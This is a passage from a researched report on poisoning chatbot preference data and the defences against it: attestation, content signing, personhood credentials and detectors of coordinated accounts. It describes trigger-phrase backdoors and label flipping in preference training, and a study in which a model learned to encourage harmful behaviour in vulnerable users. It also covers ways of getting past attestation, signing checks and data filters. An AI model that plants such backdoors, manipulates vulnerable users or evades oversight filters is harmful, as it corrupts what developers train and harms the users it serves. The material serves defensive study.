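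Training with a separate reward model was harder to poison. Reversing 5% of the comparisons had almost no effect by itself. Adding poisoned example answers made the attack work on the larger models, but not on the 1.7-billion-parameter model.

The poisoned stages reinforced each other only when they shared a trigger phrase. When two attackers used different phrases, each phrase worked separately, but the later stage's phrase dominated when a prompt contained both. Someone who can only rate answers can poison only the preference stage, while a supplier that provides both example answers and comparisons could poison both stages.

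### Does theory require large attacks?

Nika and colleagues studied a much more ambitious attacker in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*. This attacker wants the model to behave like a chosen target on all prompts, without a trigger. For DPO, they prove that the number of added comparisons, *n*, must satisfy

$$n\;\ge\;2\left\lceil\frac{\lambda}{2\xi}\big(d-\sqrt{\epsilon}\big)^2\right\rceil-N$$

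Here *d* is the distance between the starting model's parameters and the target's, and ε is the error the attacker will tolerate. λ measures how strongly training holds the model near its starting point, ξ is a constant of about 0.28, and *N* is the number of honest comparisons.

If λ is 1 and *d* − √ε is 20, the first term is about 1,440. With 1,000 honest comparisons, the attacker must add at least 440 fake ones. With 2,000, the right-hand side is negative, so the formula sets no minimum. The lower bound is therefore large only when the target is far from the starting model and the honest dataset is fairly small.

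The paper also gives upper bounds, which do grow in proportion to the honest data. Yang and colleagues take this to mean that the attacker must add many comparisons. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) says more cautiously that a large poisoned set may be needed. But an upper bound gives a number of poisoned comparisons that is sufficient. A cleverer attack might need fewer, and the theory doesn't establish how many it would need against a large dataset.

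### Why the answers differ

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the attacker's goal. Souly's and Clarke's teams planted behaviour that depended on a trigger absent from the clean data, so nothing in that data counteracted it. Nika and colleagues considered changing a model's behaviour everywhere, which honest data can counteract.

Damage to a model's general quality also depends on the share of poison. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted random parts of the training text and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The relative increase in their error measure, Δ, roughly followed

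$$\Delta\approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

where ε is the poisoned share and *C* and *a* are fitted constants. Under standard smoothness assumptions, *a* would be 2, so diluting the poison tenfold would reduce the damage a hundredfold. The fitted exponents were not whole numbers, and they varied with model size and training time. Still, more clean data reduced the damage.

An attacker who can inspect a whole dataset and pick the most useful labels can flip fewer of them than one who picks at random. Sanderson's team succeeded by reversing a randomly chosen 1% or 2% of comparisons, but they also added a trigger to those comparisons.

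Someone who wants a chatbot to recommend a particular printer falls between these cases, because the goal is narrow but ordinary users ask about printers too. Suppose a company has a million honest ratings, of which 300 compare this printer with a rival, and 73% of those favour the rival. In the simple vote count, 138 false votes for the printer produce a tie. They make up less than 0.014% of all the ratings but nearly a third of those comparing the two printers.

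### When a type of user becomes the trigger

The trigger can be a description of the user instead of a phrase, as it was in Williams and Carroll's simulation. They repeatedly trained Llama 3 8B with KTO on ratings from simulated people who talked to it about problems such as drug use. Some users' background information implied that they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. These users gave good ratings when it encouraged the harmful behaviour they wanted to engage in, while the others rewarded sensible advice.

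The model treated vulnerable users about as badly when they made up 2% of users as when they were more common. The sensible ratings came from users with different descriptions, so they did little to correct the behaviour. And 2% can be more evidence than it sounds, since 2% of 10,000 conversations is 200.

Fake accounts could copy this pattern. If they all claimed to be nurses and rewarded a certain kind of bad advice, a chatbot might learn to give that advice to real nurses. But the simulated users were more consistent than real people, and the model had a description of each one. A chatbot with little information about its users would have more trouble telling them apart.

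### What the signals would cost

The NATO researchers' highest estimate for their purchases was €252 for roughly 100,000 reactions. At that price, 200 signals would cost

$$200\times\frac{€252}{100{,}000}\approx €0.50$$

Even the 8,040 flips in the larger RankPoison experiment would cost about €20. The table compares this with two other prices: $0.26 to verify an American account by phone, assuming a new account for every rating, and $6.23 per survey to run the AI agent that researchers could not detect.

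| Number of signals | At the price of fake likes and views | With a new account for each | At the undetected agent's price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 (false ratings in the chatbot experiment) | €0.50 | $52 | $1,246 |
| 500 (Clarke's approximate minimum) | €1.26 | $130 | $3,115 |
| 8,040 (5% of 160,800 comparisons) | €20 | $2,090 | $50,089 |

So price is not much of a barrier. But the signal counts come from small models, and only the 200 signals were simulated user ratings.

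Fake chatbot ratings may cost more than fake likes. A seller of likes can send thousands of accounts to the same public post, and the buyer can watch its counter go up. Chatbot conversations are private, so each account has to start its own by logging in, entering a prompt and waiting for an answer. It may also have to read the answer to know which button to press.

The attacker also can't see whether the company stored a rating or used it for training. If the company trained on one rating in ten, the attacker would have to submit 2,000 to get 200 into the training data. Those 2,000 would cost about €5 at the price of likes, but $12,460 at the undetected agent's price. Reusing accounts would make the attack cheaper. At ten ratings per account, the attacker would need 200 accounts, which would cost $52 to verify, but the company would have a longer record of each account to examine.

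## Proving that a signal came from a real device and person

Fake accounts are cheap partly because a phone number proves little about the person using it. A company could ask for better proof that a recording came from a real sensor, that nobody has altered the program that sent it, and that each account belongs to a different person.

Any one of these three requirements can be met without the others. Filming a deepfake on a screen with an ordinary phone produces a recording from a real sensor. One operator can run genuine, unaltered apps on a hundred phones. A real person with a single account can alter an app so that it reports videos they never watched. A paid actor with one account, an unaltered app and a working camera meets all three requirements even if the smile they record is insincere.

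### Signing a recording inside the camera

Most of these proofs rely on digital signatures. A device keeps a secret number, its private key, and uses it to compute a signature for a particular file or message. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but can't create a new one. An organisation that the person checking the signature already trusts issues a certificate linking the public key to a type of device or program.

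The best-known standard for signing pictures and video comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group backed by Adobe, Google, Microsoft and others. The format appears in C2PA's *Content Credentials*, and Lynch and Hanna (2025), in *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust*, explain how Google uses it for photos on its Pixel 10 phones:

1. The phone's security chip creates a private key and keeps it inside the chip.
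2. The phone sends Google evidence, signed by its hardware, that the key is in the chip, that the phone started up with a certified version of Android and that the camera app is genuine. Google then issues a certificate for the key.
3. When someone takes a photo, the app records how the camera made it. The record includes a hash, a short code computed from the photo that no longer matches if anyone changes the picture. The chip signs the record, and the app stores it in the photo's file.
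4. An editing program that supports the standard keeps the original record and adds a signed description of each change.
5. A checking program recomputes the hash, checks the signature and confirms that the certificate leads back to an issuer on C2PA's approved list.

A company that learns from faces needs video instead of photos. C2PA extended its standard to live video in version 2.3, released in January 2026. In a demonstration by Haller, software splits the stream into segments a few seconds long and adds a signed message to each, so a viewer's player can detect a segment that someone has changed or moved. A feedback system would also have to link each video to the answer the person was reacting to. It could send a new random number with each answer and have the phone sign that number along with the video, so that nobody could reuse an old video.

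Signed capture doesn't limit how many reactions one person can send. To protect photographers' privacy, Google uses each key for only one photo, so nobody can link two photos to the same phone. If a feedback system worked the same way, 1,000 signed smiles from one phone would look like they came from 1,000 phones.

The signing software also signs any data that reaches it, real or fake. C2PA's own security guidance describes an attacker who inserts false data between the lens and the camera's processor. For this reason, *Signing Right Away* (2025) argues for signing much closer to the sensor.

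Even a signature from the sensor itself does not protect against a screen held in front of the lens, which *Origin Lens* (2026) lists as an unsolved problem. *Mitigating S-RAHA* (2026) describes a separate detector that might catch the screen. It looks for interference patterns, blurred edges and uneven lighting, and it classified 98.89% of its test images correctly. However, it is weaker on high-quality photos of modern OLED screens and has not yet been tested against people trying to fool it.

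### Nikon's withdrawn certificates

Nikon (2025) announced signed photos for its Z6III camera on August 27, 2025. About a week later, the photographer Adam Horshack found that the camera's multiple-exposure mode, which combines several pictures into one, would accept a picture from a camera without the signing feature and sign the result. He later used the same flaw to get a valid signature on an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), the signed picture was an exact digital copy of the AI image, not a photo of a screen.

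Nikon suspended the service and told customers in September that it would revoke every certificate it had issued. But a camera that already had a certificate could keep signing until its owner next connected it to Nikon's online service. The available checking programs also didn't look for revoked certificates unless the user changed a setting. When Horshack changed that setting, his fakes failed the check.

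The problem outlasted the news coverage. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, report that more than six months after the withdrawal, an Adobe tool still showed the signature on a Nikon-signed AI image as valid. Another approved tool called it invalid, and neither mentioned that Nikon had withdrawn the certificate. (They date the withdrawal to November 2025, although Nikon announced it in September.)

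Golaszewski and colleagues also found faults in the C2PA standard. It makes the check for withdrawn certificates optional, and it allows someone to replace a file's trusted timestamp without detection. They also changed the location stored in a photo from a Pixel 10 Pro, and an approved tool displayed the false location. C2PA approves products largely on the manufacturers' own reports, without examining the products' code. The researchers say version 2.3 of the standard adopted some of their suggestions, but version 2.4, from April 2026, addressed none of their remaining concerns.

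A company that collects reactions through its own app could avoid several of these faults by always checking for withdrawn certificates and rejecting recordings that arrive late. Nikon's original mistake is harder to rule out. Horshack used an ordinary camera feature to pass a false picture to the signing software, so he didn't have to break the cryptography or extract the camera's key. Any phone or app with enough features could have a similar gap.

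### Checking the phone and its software

Most feedback is a click, a rating or a report of watch time, so there is no recording to sign. The company can instead check the device and app that sent the feedback, which is called device attestation. On Android, the company's server sends the phone a random number. The phone's secure hardware signs a statement containing that number, the state of the operating system, the date of its last security update and the identity of the app. The server checks that the signing key's certificates lead back to Google. MacDonald and Herwig's *AttestLens* describes Google's Play Integrity as the main such system on Android. Play Integrity gives app developers a verdict on the app, the device and the account.

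Apple and the internet company Cloudflare have deployed Privacy Pass, a standard for anonymous tokens. It lets the owner of an Apple device skip a CAPTCHA once Apple has confirmed that the device is genuine. Porcelli (2026) points out in *Clear Human Web* that such a token shows a website only that the device is genuine, so a program could still be controlling the browser.

Attestation depends on manufacturers keeping their signing keys secret, and some have not. A-SIT Plus' *Leaked Keyboxes* warns that anyone with a copied key can produce statements that look authentic unless the server checks for withdrawn keys. That check works only after Google learns of the leak and withdraws the key. Licel's *The Device Passes Attestation. The Attacker Says Thanks* (2026) reports that some leaked keys were still passing as genuine hardware in August. Licel sells a product that detects leaked keys, so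 it has a reason to stress the danger, but some delay between a leak and the key's withdrawal is unavoidable.

Le Guevel (2026) got an altered phone past hardware attestation without stealing a key, by having a clean phone answer the check for it. The developers of GrapheneOS, a privacy-focused operating system based on Android, regard stealing keys as the only practical way to bypass attestation, a view that now looks too optimistic. Software errors can also undermine the check, as the Black Hat talk *Breaking Chains* (2025) found in an attestation system meant to stop bots.

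An attacker can also use genuine phones. The phone banks that sell fake likes consist of real handsets, which could pass attestation while playing videos that nobody is watching. And if someone points an unaltered phone at a screen showing a deepfake, the recording will still have a valid signature, because both the phone and the app are genuine.

Attestation still makes some fakes more expensive. If it blocks apps altered to report false views, an attacker who wants a million completed views of 30-second clips in a day needs about 350 phones playing clips around the clock.

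### One credential per person

A personhood credential is meant to limit the number of accounts instead. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), from OpenAI, Microsoft, several universities and other organisations, set out the idea in *Personhood credentials*. An issuer, which could be a government or a private body, checks that someone is a real person and hasn't already received a credential from it. The check has to involve something offline, such as a visit in person or a passport, because an AI system can't appear in person. The credential expires or requires periodic new checks, which makes it harder to sell permanently.

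The holder can then use the credential on many websites without showing it to any of them. One way to do this is to store a secret number *s* in the credential and compute a different pseudonym for each site:

$$\text{pseudonym}=F(s,\ \text{site})$$

*F* always gives the same result for the same inputs, but its results look random to anyone who doesn't know *s*. The holder's device also supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the pseudonym comes from a valid credential without revealing *s* or the credential. If the same person tries to open a second account, the site receives the same pseudonym and can refuse. Another site receives an unrelated pseudonym, so the two sites can't use the pseudonyms to tell that they share a user. In the design that Adler and colleagues propose, they can't do so even with the issuer's help.

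A site can also count how many ratings each pseudonym submits and ignore any above a limit. This works only as well as the limit on credentials. If a site accepts several issuers, and issuer *i* allows each person *k<sub>i</sub>* identities on that site, the number of identities one person can have there is at most

$$N\le\sum_i k_i$$

If a site accepts three issuers that each allow one account per person, a person can open three accounts. An attacker who wants 200 accounts then needs the credentials of at least 67 people, compared with 200 people if the site accepts only one issuer. These minimums don't hold if an issuer is dishonest or careless.

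### Identity systems in late 2026

World, co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, runs the best-known private system. A spherical device called an Orb photographs a person's face and irises, checks that they haven't enrolled before and issues a World ID. The company says it has verified about 18 million people. According to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026), people can download the app almost anywhere, but they still have to visit an Orb to fully prove they are human.

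In October 2026 World made a version for Zoom calls generally available to large companies. It compares the face recorded by the Orb with a new selfie and with frames from the call (Torpey, 2026, *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes*). If all three match, other people on the call see a badge marking the participant as human. The badge lasts 24 hours by default, and employers can extend it to 30 days. That may suit meetings between colleagues, but when the badge is used for feedback, the owner could hand over the account or replace the video long before it expires.

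In October, World also launched tools for banks and for verifying AI agents (Singal, 2026, *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*). A verified agent's feedback might still not reflect its owner's opinion, since the owner might never have read the answer the agent rated.

In June 2026, Mozilla and Cloudflare announced PACT, a plan to build anonymous credentials into browsers without requiring a scan. It would give a token to someone who already has something reasonably scarce, such as a paid subscription, an established account or a phone number. Porcelli objects that these things cost an attacker no more than they cost an ordinary user. That weakness is serious if the token depends on a phone number that costs 26 cents to verify, but less so if it depends on an account with years of history.

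Governments could supply stronger evidence. European Union law requires every member state to offer residents a free digital identity wallet by the end of December 2026. Each wallet must contain identity data unique to its holder within that country. But any organisation that wants data from a wallet has to register first, which few websites would want to do.

Porcelli proposes that a single registered issuer check the wallet and give the person a limited number of anonymous tokens to spend on other websites. The tokens rely on blind signatures, a technique from the early 1980s that lets an issuer sign a number without seeing it. In simplified form, the person's browser chooses a random number *m* for the token and another random number *r* to disguise it. The issuer has a public key (*n*, *e*) and a private key *d*. All the arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by *n*:

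$$m' = m\,r^{e},\qquad s' = (m')^{d} = m^{d}\,r,\qquad s = \frac{s'}{r} = m^{d}$$

The browser sends the disguised number *m′* to the issuer, which returns the signature *s′*. The browser then divides *s′* by *r* to get *s*, a valid signature on *m*. A website can check *s* with the public key. The issuer has never seen *m* or *s*, so it can't recognise the token later, even if the website shares the token with it.

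Nobody has deployed the full system, and the wallet's current design can't enforce a limit per person. A user can delete a pseudonym and get another, so a limit of, say, 50 tokens applies to each pseudonym instead. European officials have discussed limiting each person to a fixed number of pseudonyms, partly as a defence against troll farms, but Porcelli found no wallet that supports this. The tokens would also suit reading a site better than rating its content. Porcelli notes that comments and votes require a site to recognise returning visitors and be able to refuse them, which would take a lasting pseudonym for each site.

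### Renting out a credential

People can sell the use of their credentials, and cryptography cannot show whether the rightful owner is at the keyboard. Adler and colleagues warn of "authentication farms", where people pass the check and then hand their accounts to bots.

This has already happened to Idena, a system that verified people by having them all solve puzzles at the same time. Research cited by Porcelli found that many of Idena's members belonged to hidden pools, and that the operators of most pools, at best, paid members for access to their keys. By May 2022, 23 groups or individuals controlled at least about 40% of the accounts. Idena's puzzles confirmed that humans were taking part, but not that they were acting independently. An iris scan or a passport check has the same limitation once enrolment is over, although each system's rules affect how easy it is to rent an account.

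Renting credentials does at least cost attackers money. Porcelli also cites a study of a marketplace where AI agents pay people a median of $25 for tasks that include credential fraud and getting around login checks. If renting a credential cost $25 and each one allowed a single rating, the 200 false ratings in the chatbot experiment would cost $5,000, compared with $52 for 200 phone checks. At ten ratings per credential, they would cost $500. The real price could be much lower in places where $25 is a large sum.

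Checking users again frequently would make a rented credential less useful, but would also annoy honest users. Cryptographers have proposed harsher deterrents. One reveals the owner's identity if someone uses a token too many times, and another lets the buyer of a token steal the seller's secret. Both would punish people whose credentials were stolen as well as those who sold them, and neither is part of the Privacy Pass standard.

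### Privacy, exclusion and control

Regulators have objected mainly to how World collects its data. In May 2024, Hong Kong's privacy commissioner ordered it to stop scanning, calling the collection of face and iris images "unnecessary and excessive". In May 2025, Kenya's High Court ordered World to delete the data it had collected there, because it had induced people to consent by giving them its cryptocurrency. The Philippine privacy commission reached a similar conclusion that October and ordered World to stop. Torpey lists Spain, Portugal and Indonesia among the other countries that have intervened.

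World responds that users don't have to give their photos to Altman or anyone else at the company. The Orb's signed image stays on the user's phone, and the project publishes its code. This addresses who holds the images, but not the Kenyan and Philippine finding that paying people had made their consent invalid.

The broader case for anonymous credentials is that the likely alternative is worse. Adler and colleagues fear that websites overrun by bots will demand legal identification and end up with a record of everything each person does. Age checks in the American states that require them give this fear some support. According to research cited by Porcelli, one provider serves more than 60% of the sites that check ages in those states, and it often asks for face photos, identity documents and the name of the site the person wants to visit.

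However, the promised anonymity is incomplete. A site can link someone's visits by their internet address even when their tokens don't. In Porcelli's current design, the issuer records only a pseudonym and how often that pseudonym has collected tokens, but a government that runs the issuer or obtains its records can find out who holds tokens. A chatbot company also already knows a lot about its users from their logins and conversations. An anonymous credential would stop it from learning their legal names or following them to other sites, but not from keeping a history of their ratings.

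Any single test also leaves some people out. *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (2024) notes that not everyone has an iris to scan, and that a biometric error can exclude someone permanently because they can't change their body. Europe's wallet excludes people who live elsewhere or lack a suitable personal device. Device attestation can exclude people who have replaced their phone's operating system. A company that accepted only verified feedback would train its model without these people's preferences. If it accepted unverified feedback but gave it less weight, they would still have less influence.

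Adler and colleagues and the developers of GrapheneOS both want to spread control more widely. Adler's team recommends several independent issuers that use different kinds of evidence, so that someone who distrusts the government or an iris scanner can go elsewhere. The GrapheneOS developers recommend that apps query the phone's hardware directly, so they can accept operating systems other than the ones Google certifies. Both proposals give people a choice but make security harder, because each additional issuer lets everyone, including an attacker, open more accounts, and each additional operating system is another the company has to assess.

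Even though Porcelli's tokens are anonymous, a government could stop someone from getting new ones by cancelling their identity data, though any they already held would work until they expired. Porcelli accepts this government power as a consequence of relying on state identity. It would matter more if people needed the tokens for much of the web than if they needed them only to rate a chatbot's answers.

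The table assumes that the company checks for withdrawn keys and certificates.

| Method | Fakes it stops | Fakes it misses | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed capture | Video swapped or edited after the camera signs it | Acting, masks, screens, false data that reaches the signing software | Good for how it works and fails, from real products and an independent security analysis, mostly on photos. Its effect on feedback is untested |
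| Device attestation | Altered apps and simulated phones | Phone banks, stolen keys not yet withdrawn, answers from another phone, a genuine phone filming a screen | Good that bypasses exist, weak on how many fakes it prevents |
| Anonymous device tokens in browsers | Simple bots without a genuine device | Bots and AI agents running on genuine devices | Widely deployed, but evidence of a token is evidence of a device only |
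| Personhood credentials | One person opening hundreds of accounts | Rented credentials, paid raters, AI agents acting for their owners | Strong for the cryptography. Idena is a documented failure through renting, and no trial has measured the effect on ratings |
| All three proofs together | Most cheap, automated fakes | A real person who lends a credential, films a screen with a genuine phone or gives a paid opinion | An inference from the separate results |

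## Detecting coordinated and automated behaviour

Banks of phones and rented credentials can pass checks on devices and people, but the accounts still have to click, rate or watch something. Detectors search records of this activity for patterns that real users rarely produce.

### What detectors look at

Nilforushan and colleagues sort the evidence about an automated visitor into four kinds: its network connection, its browser, traces of automation software, and its behaviour. Defenders can also check whether these agree. For example, a browser is suspicious if it reports one operating system to the page and another in its network requests. Many accounts on one device or internet address may belong to one operator, although thousands of real people at a university can also share one address.

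Timing can reveal scripts that act at regular intervals or accounts that all become active in the same few minutes. In recommender systems, some detectors measure how far an account's ratings differ from everyone else's. *SemanticShield* (2025) describes an earlier method that combined this measure with a search for the item that a group of suspect accounts was promoting.

Mouse movements can reveal a bot because people rarely move a mouse in a straight line. On a scale where 1 is a perfectly direct path, the human recordings used by Choudhary and colleagues averaged 0.55. They set their simulated simple bots to average 0.92.

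A single account often does too little to look suspicious. The accounts that delivered fake likes to the NATO researchers supplied only three or four reactions each. Detectors therefore also compare accounts with one another. This method rests on the assumption, as *Beyond Disinformation* (2026) puts it, that legitimate users show some uniqueness in what they do.

### Finding accounts that act in step

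Luceri, Salkar and colleagues (2025), in *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok*, applied this idea to about 793,000 videos on the 2024 US election, posted by 238,000 accounts in August and September of that year. Their method has five steps:

1. Choose one kind of behaviour and list what each account did. One list held the exact sequence of hashtags in each video's description. Others held the websites an account linked to, or the five-minute intervals in which it posted.
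2. Give rare items more weight than common ones, since thousands of people may use a popular hashtag independently.
3. Calculate how similar each pair of accounts is, from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (the same items in the same proportions), and link similar accounts in a network.
4. Score each account by its centrality, which is high when the account closely resembles many others that also resemble one another.
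5. Keep the accounts in the top 2% by centrality and inspect them by hand.

The researchers used a stricter cut-off for posting times. They kept only the strongest 0.5% of links, and then only the top 5% of accounts.

A common formula for the weight in step 2 is

$$w = \text{number of uses}\times\ln\frac{N}{d}$$

where *N* is the number of accounts and *d* is how many of them used the item. Among 1,000 accounts, a hashtag sequence used by 500 gets a weight of 0.69, and one used by five gets 5.3. The similarity of two accounts is the cosine of the angle between their lists of weights. If two accounts have each used the popular sequence once and a different rare one once, their similarity is only 0.02. If they share the rare sequence as well, it is 1.

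In the August data, the hashtag lists led to 68 accounts that used identical sequences. Their usernames began with the same candidate's name, their videos carried the same watermark, and they posted within five minutes of one another. More than a third of the videos had synthetic voices. The website lists led to 16 accounts promoting one film about another candidate in August and 33 in September.

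Other signals didn't reveal coordination. Duets and stitches, in which users build on someone else's video, produced no suspicious groups. Video replies to comments produced a group of committed partisans who argued a lot but didn't synchronise their posts. The researchers had no list of all the fake accounts, so they couldn't calculate how many the method had missed.

A chatbot company could compare accounts by the unusual topics they rate, but an attacker could respond by mixing in ordinary ratings. If two accounts have each rated 21 equally rare topics and share only the one the attacker is targeting, their similarity is 1/21, or about 0.05.

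### Why a tight group proves little

A rule that keeps the top 2% of accounts will always find some, even if nobody is coordinating. Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026), in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, therefore compared each pair of accounts with what chance would produce. They calculated *p*, the probability that two independent accounts would act on the same items at least as closely in time, and scored the pair as

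$$Y=-\ln p-1$$

Independent pairs average zero. One practical test can detect a coordinated group of *k* accounts among *n* if the group's average score is above roughly

$$\frac{\sqrt n}{k-1}$$

Among 10,000 accounts, a group of 101 needs an average score of 1, or a *p* of about one in seven, to be detected. A group of 11 needs an average of 10, or a *p* of about one in 60,000. The test therefore detects small groups only if they act almost in unison, which favours an attacker who needs only a few accounts.

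Iannucci and colleagues tested their methods on 26 known influence campaigns, using seven kinds of action such as reposting and using a hashtag. Almost every network contained an unusually dense group of accounts, whether or not that group matched the campaign. They gave the method the number of campaign accounts to look for, but when they combined all seven kinds of action, typically only 4% to 22% of the flagged accounts belonged to the campaign, depending on how they modelled chance.

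The simplest models of chance, which ignored people's daily routines, worked best. This suggests that the known campaigns had made little effort to imitate ordinary timing. That may be why platforms caught them. If so, tests on known campaigns make detectors look better than they are.

Real people also coordinate. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025) gives the example of activists and notes that researchers have had only limited success in distinguishing authentic from inauthentic coordination. Fans who agree to upvote a singer's new video would look much like a paid campaign.

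### Fake profiles copied from real people

Detectors that look for fake users in recommender systems do very well against invented profiles. In *Auditing Representation-Space Fraud Detection*, Swarup, Shrivastava and Thakur (2026) tested their detector against fake profiles made by copying a real user's history and inserting one to three target items. The table gives the probability that the detector ranks a random fake as more suspicious than a random real user, where guessing would score 0.5.

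| Dataset | Invented profiles | Copied profiles |
|---|---|---|
| MovieLens (films) | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| Amazon (musical instruments) | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| CiaoDVD (films) | 0.88 | 0.85 |

An older method based on unusual ratings also failed on MovieLens, falling from 0.98 to 0.58. The researchers couldn't explain why the datasets differed so much, so a good result on one dataset is weak evidence that a method will work on another.

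The learned detector failed because it used the vectors that a recommender, LightGCN, had computed for each user instead of the profiles themselves. LightGCN gives similar vectors to users with nearly the same items. Swarup and colleagues prove that if fake and real users look identical in a summary like these vectors, no detector that relies on the summary can beat guessing.

A much simpler check worked better. For each profile, the researchers found the other profile with the greatest overlap, measured as

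$$J(A,B)=\frac{\text{items in both}}{\text{items in either}}$$

If an attacker copies a history of 165 films and replaces three, the copy and the original share 162 of 168 films, an overlap of 0.96. Few real people match a stranger that closely. A check for such overlap scored 0.92 to 0.97 on the copied profiles, but averaged over different cut-offs, only 50% to 57% of the profiles it flagged were fake. An adaptive attacker could also combine parts of several people's histories, which the researchers did not test.

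Swarup's team also found that a careless simulation can make a detector look better than it is. Their attack program had always placed the target items at the end of the copied history. A model that reads items in order detected these fakes almost perfectly, but its score fell to 0.90 when the researchers put the targets in more natural positions.

Newer attacks also coordinate the profiles. In *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems*, Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026) had one AI agent direct a group of others that changed roles as the attack progressed. They report that this made representative detectors less effective and promoted the target more than earlier attacks did.

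### Bots that learn to avoid detection

*Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues, 2026) analyses a five-day experiment on a purpose-built social network with 225 human accounts and 80 bots. The bots' controller had learned by trial and error, earning rewards for influencing people and penalties when a detector suspended its accounts.

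Detectors trained on older public datasets were right about 39% to 56% of the time, which is at best little better than guessing. A detector that called every account a bot was right 51% of the time, so bots seem to have made up about half the accounts in this comparison.

Retraining improved the detectors' F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1 and are high only if a detector finds most bots and wrongly flags few people. One detector's score rose from 0.56 to 0.72, and a language model's rose from 0.48 to 0.75. But retraining required correctly labelled accounts from the same campaign, which a platform wouldn't have when an attack begins. The bots' behaviour had also been recorded beforehand, so they couldn't adapt to the retrained detectors.

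Participants' reports also helped identify bots. Of the accounts reported once, 47% were bots, as were six of the seven accounts reported four times. Combining reports with the detectors' predictions worked better than using either alone, but nobody reported 38 of the 80 bots. User reports would help even less with chatbot ratings, because users can't see one another's ratings.

Bots with realistic social connections are harder to detect. In *Beyond Individual Mimicry* (2026), detectors that use the connections between accounts had F1 scores of 0.60 to 0.70 on bots driven by language models, compared with 0.85 to 0.95 on older datasets.

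### Synthetic mouse movements

The straightness of pointer movements is a poor test on its own. A detector that Choudhary and colleagues trained only on straightness labelled every session an AI agent, so it caught all the agents but misclassified everyone else. They also caught every agent by combining two other measurements, how often the browser recorded mouse activity and how often a click occurred without the pointer first moving to that spot. Both rely on gaps that automation software leaves in the record.

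Nilforushan and colleagues showed in November 2026 that this advantage depends on the software. Their agent evaded all the checks in their own benchmark, but only when they disguised both its browser and its movements. So the perfect result from July holds for agents built on common automation tools, but not for attackers who build their own. Even then, the agent may be detectable by its pauses, since it has to wait for a language model to decide what to do next.

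### Filtering the data before training

A company can also ignore who sent the data and look for strange examples in the training set. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested five such filters. Each scores every example and discards the most unusual:

- One measures the distance from the average of the example's class, such as all emails labelled as spam.
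- Another measures that distance only along the line between the two classes' averages.
- A third trains a model on all the data and discards the examples it fits worst.
- The fourth finds the main patterns in the data and discards whatever they don't explain.
- The last discards examples that are far from their five nearest neighbours.

These filters stopped the older attacks the researchers tried. If poisoned examples make up 3% of the data and stand out, a filter that discards the strangest 5% of examples can remove them all. Koh and colleagues then designed attacks to get past the filters. They defeated the nearest-neighbour filter by placing many poisoned examples close together, so that each had plenty of neighbours. For the other filters, they searched for the most damaging examples that would still score as normal. With 3% poison, the error rate rose from 3% to 24% for a spam classifier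 and from 12% to 29% for a program judging film reviews. The attackers knew the clean training data and the test data, which outsiders usually wouldn't.

Later tests on language and image models have had similar results. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) told a model to love a chosen subject, such as the United Kingdom, while it wrote short answers to unrelated questions. They removed every answer that mentioned the subject, then trained other models on the rest. Those models still became much more likely to name the subject as a favourite.

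Two filters caught at most 6% of these answers, although they had removed every example of an older attack that used an obvious trigger word. One of the filters was a language model that the researchers had told exactly how the attack worked. Having another model reword every answer didn't reliably stop the attack either.

Someone with a few hundred ratings could not easily copy this attack. The training sets in the main experiments contained only poisoned answers. Unlike in Souly's experiments, success depended on the share of the data that was poisoned, so the attack was about as strong with 2,000 poisoned answers out of 5,000 as with 4,000 out of 10,000. The attackers also wrote the answers themselves.

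The closest test on preference data involved an image generator. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) describes an attack that adds pairs of subtly altered images with believable preference labels. When set to wrongly flag 1% of clean pairs, each of six detectors found fewer than 7% of the poisoned pairs. When set to wrongly flag 5%, the best detector found 23.8%. People who judged the poisoned pairs without knowing the labels agreed with 92% of the labels, so checking them by hand wouldn't have exposed the attack.

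Other filters have done no better:

- In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025), discarding the half of the data that a model fitted worst removed 48% of the poison, about what discarding half at random would have done.
- *SafeTune* (2026) found that filtering examples of code for designing computer chips reduced a backdoor's success only from 94% to 91% on one model and from 96% to 94% on another.
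- Most of the filters in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) found no poisoned examples at all.

A false thumbs up may be even harder to filter because only the click is false. The chatbot wrote the rated answer, so the text can look normal.

### What a good detector leaves behind

Suppose 1% of a service's 1,000,000 accounts are fake. Its detector catches 95% of the fakes and wrongly flags 1% of real users.

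| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake accounts | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |
| Real users | 9,900 | 980,100 | 990,000 |

More than half of the flagged accounts belong to real people, although the detector is right about 99% of the time. In general, the share of flagged accounts that are fake is

$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t+(1-\pi)f}$$

where π is the share of all accounts that are fake, *t* is the share of fakes the detector catches and *f* is the share of real users it wrongly flags. If only 0.1% of accounts were fake, the same detector would flag 950 fakes and 9,990 real people, so fewer than 9% of the flagged accounts would be fake.

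The 500 missed accounts could be enough for an attack. Hillel's team used 200 ratings to plant false preferences in a small chatbot, and Clarke's team needed about 500 poisoned examples to produce its hidden behaviour. Even if ten attackers split the accounts evenly, each could submit 200 ratings by using each of their 50 accounts four times.

The missed accounts are also unlikely to be a random sample. A detector with a 95% detection rate could catch every careless spammer but miss every account run by one careful attacker. A company therefore needs to know how its detector performs against the attacks that are hardest to detect, as well as on average.

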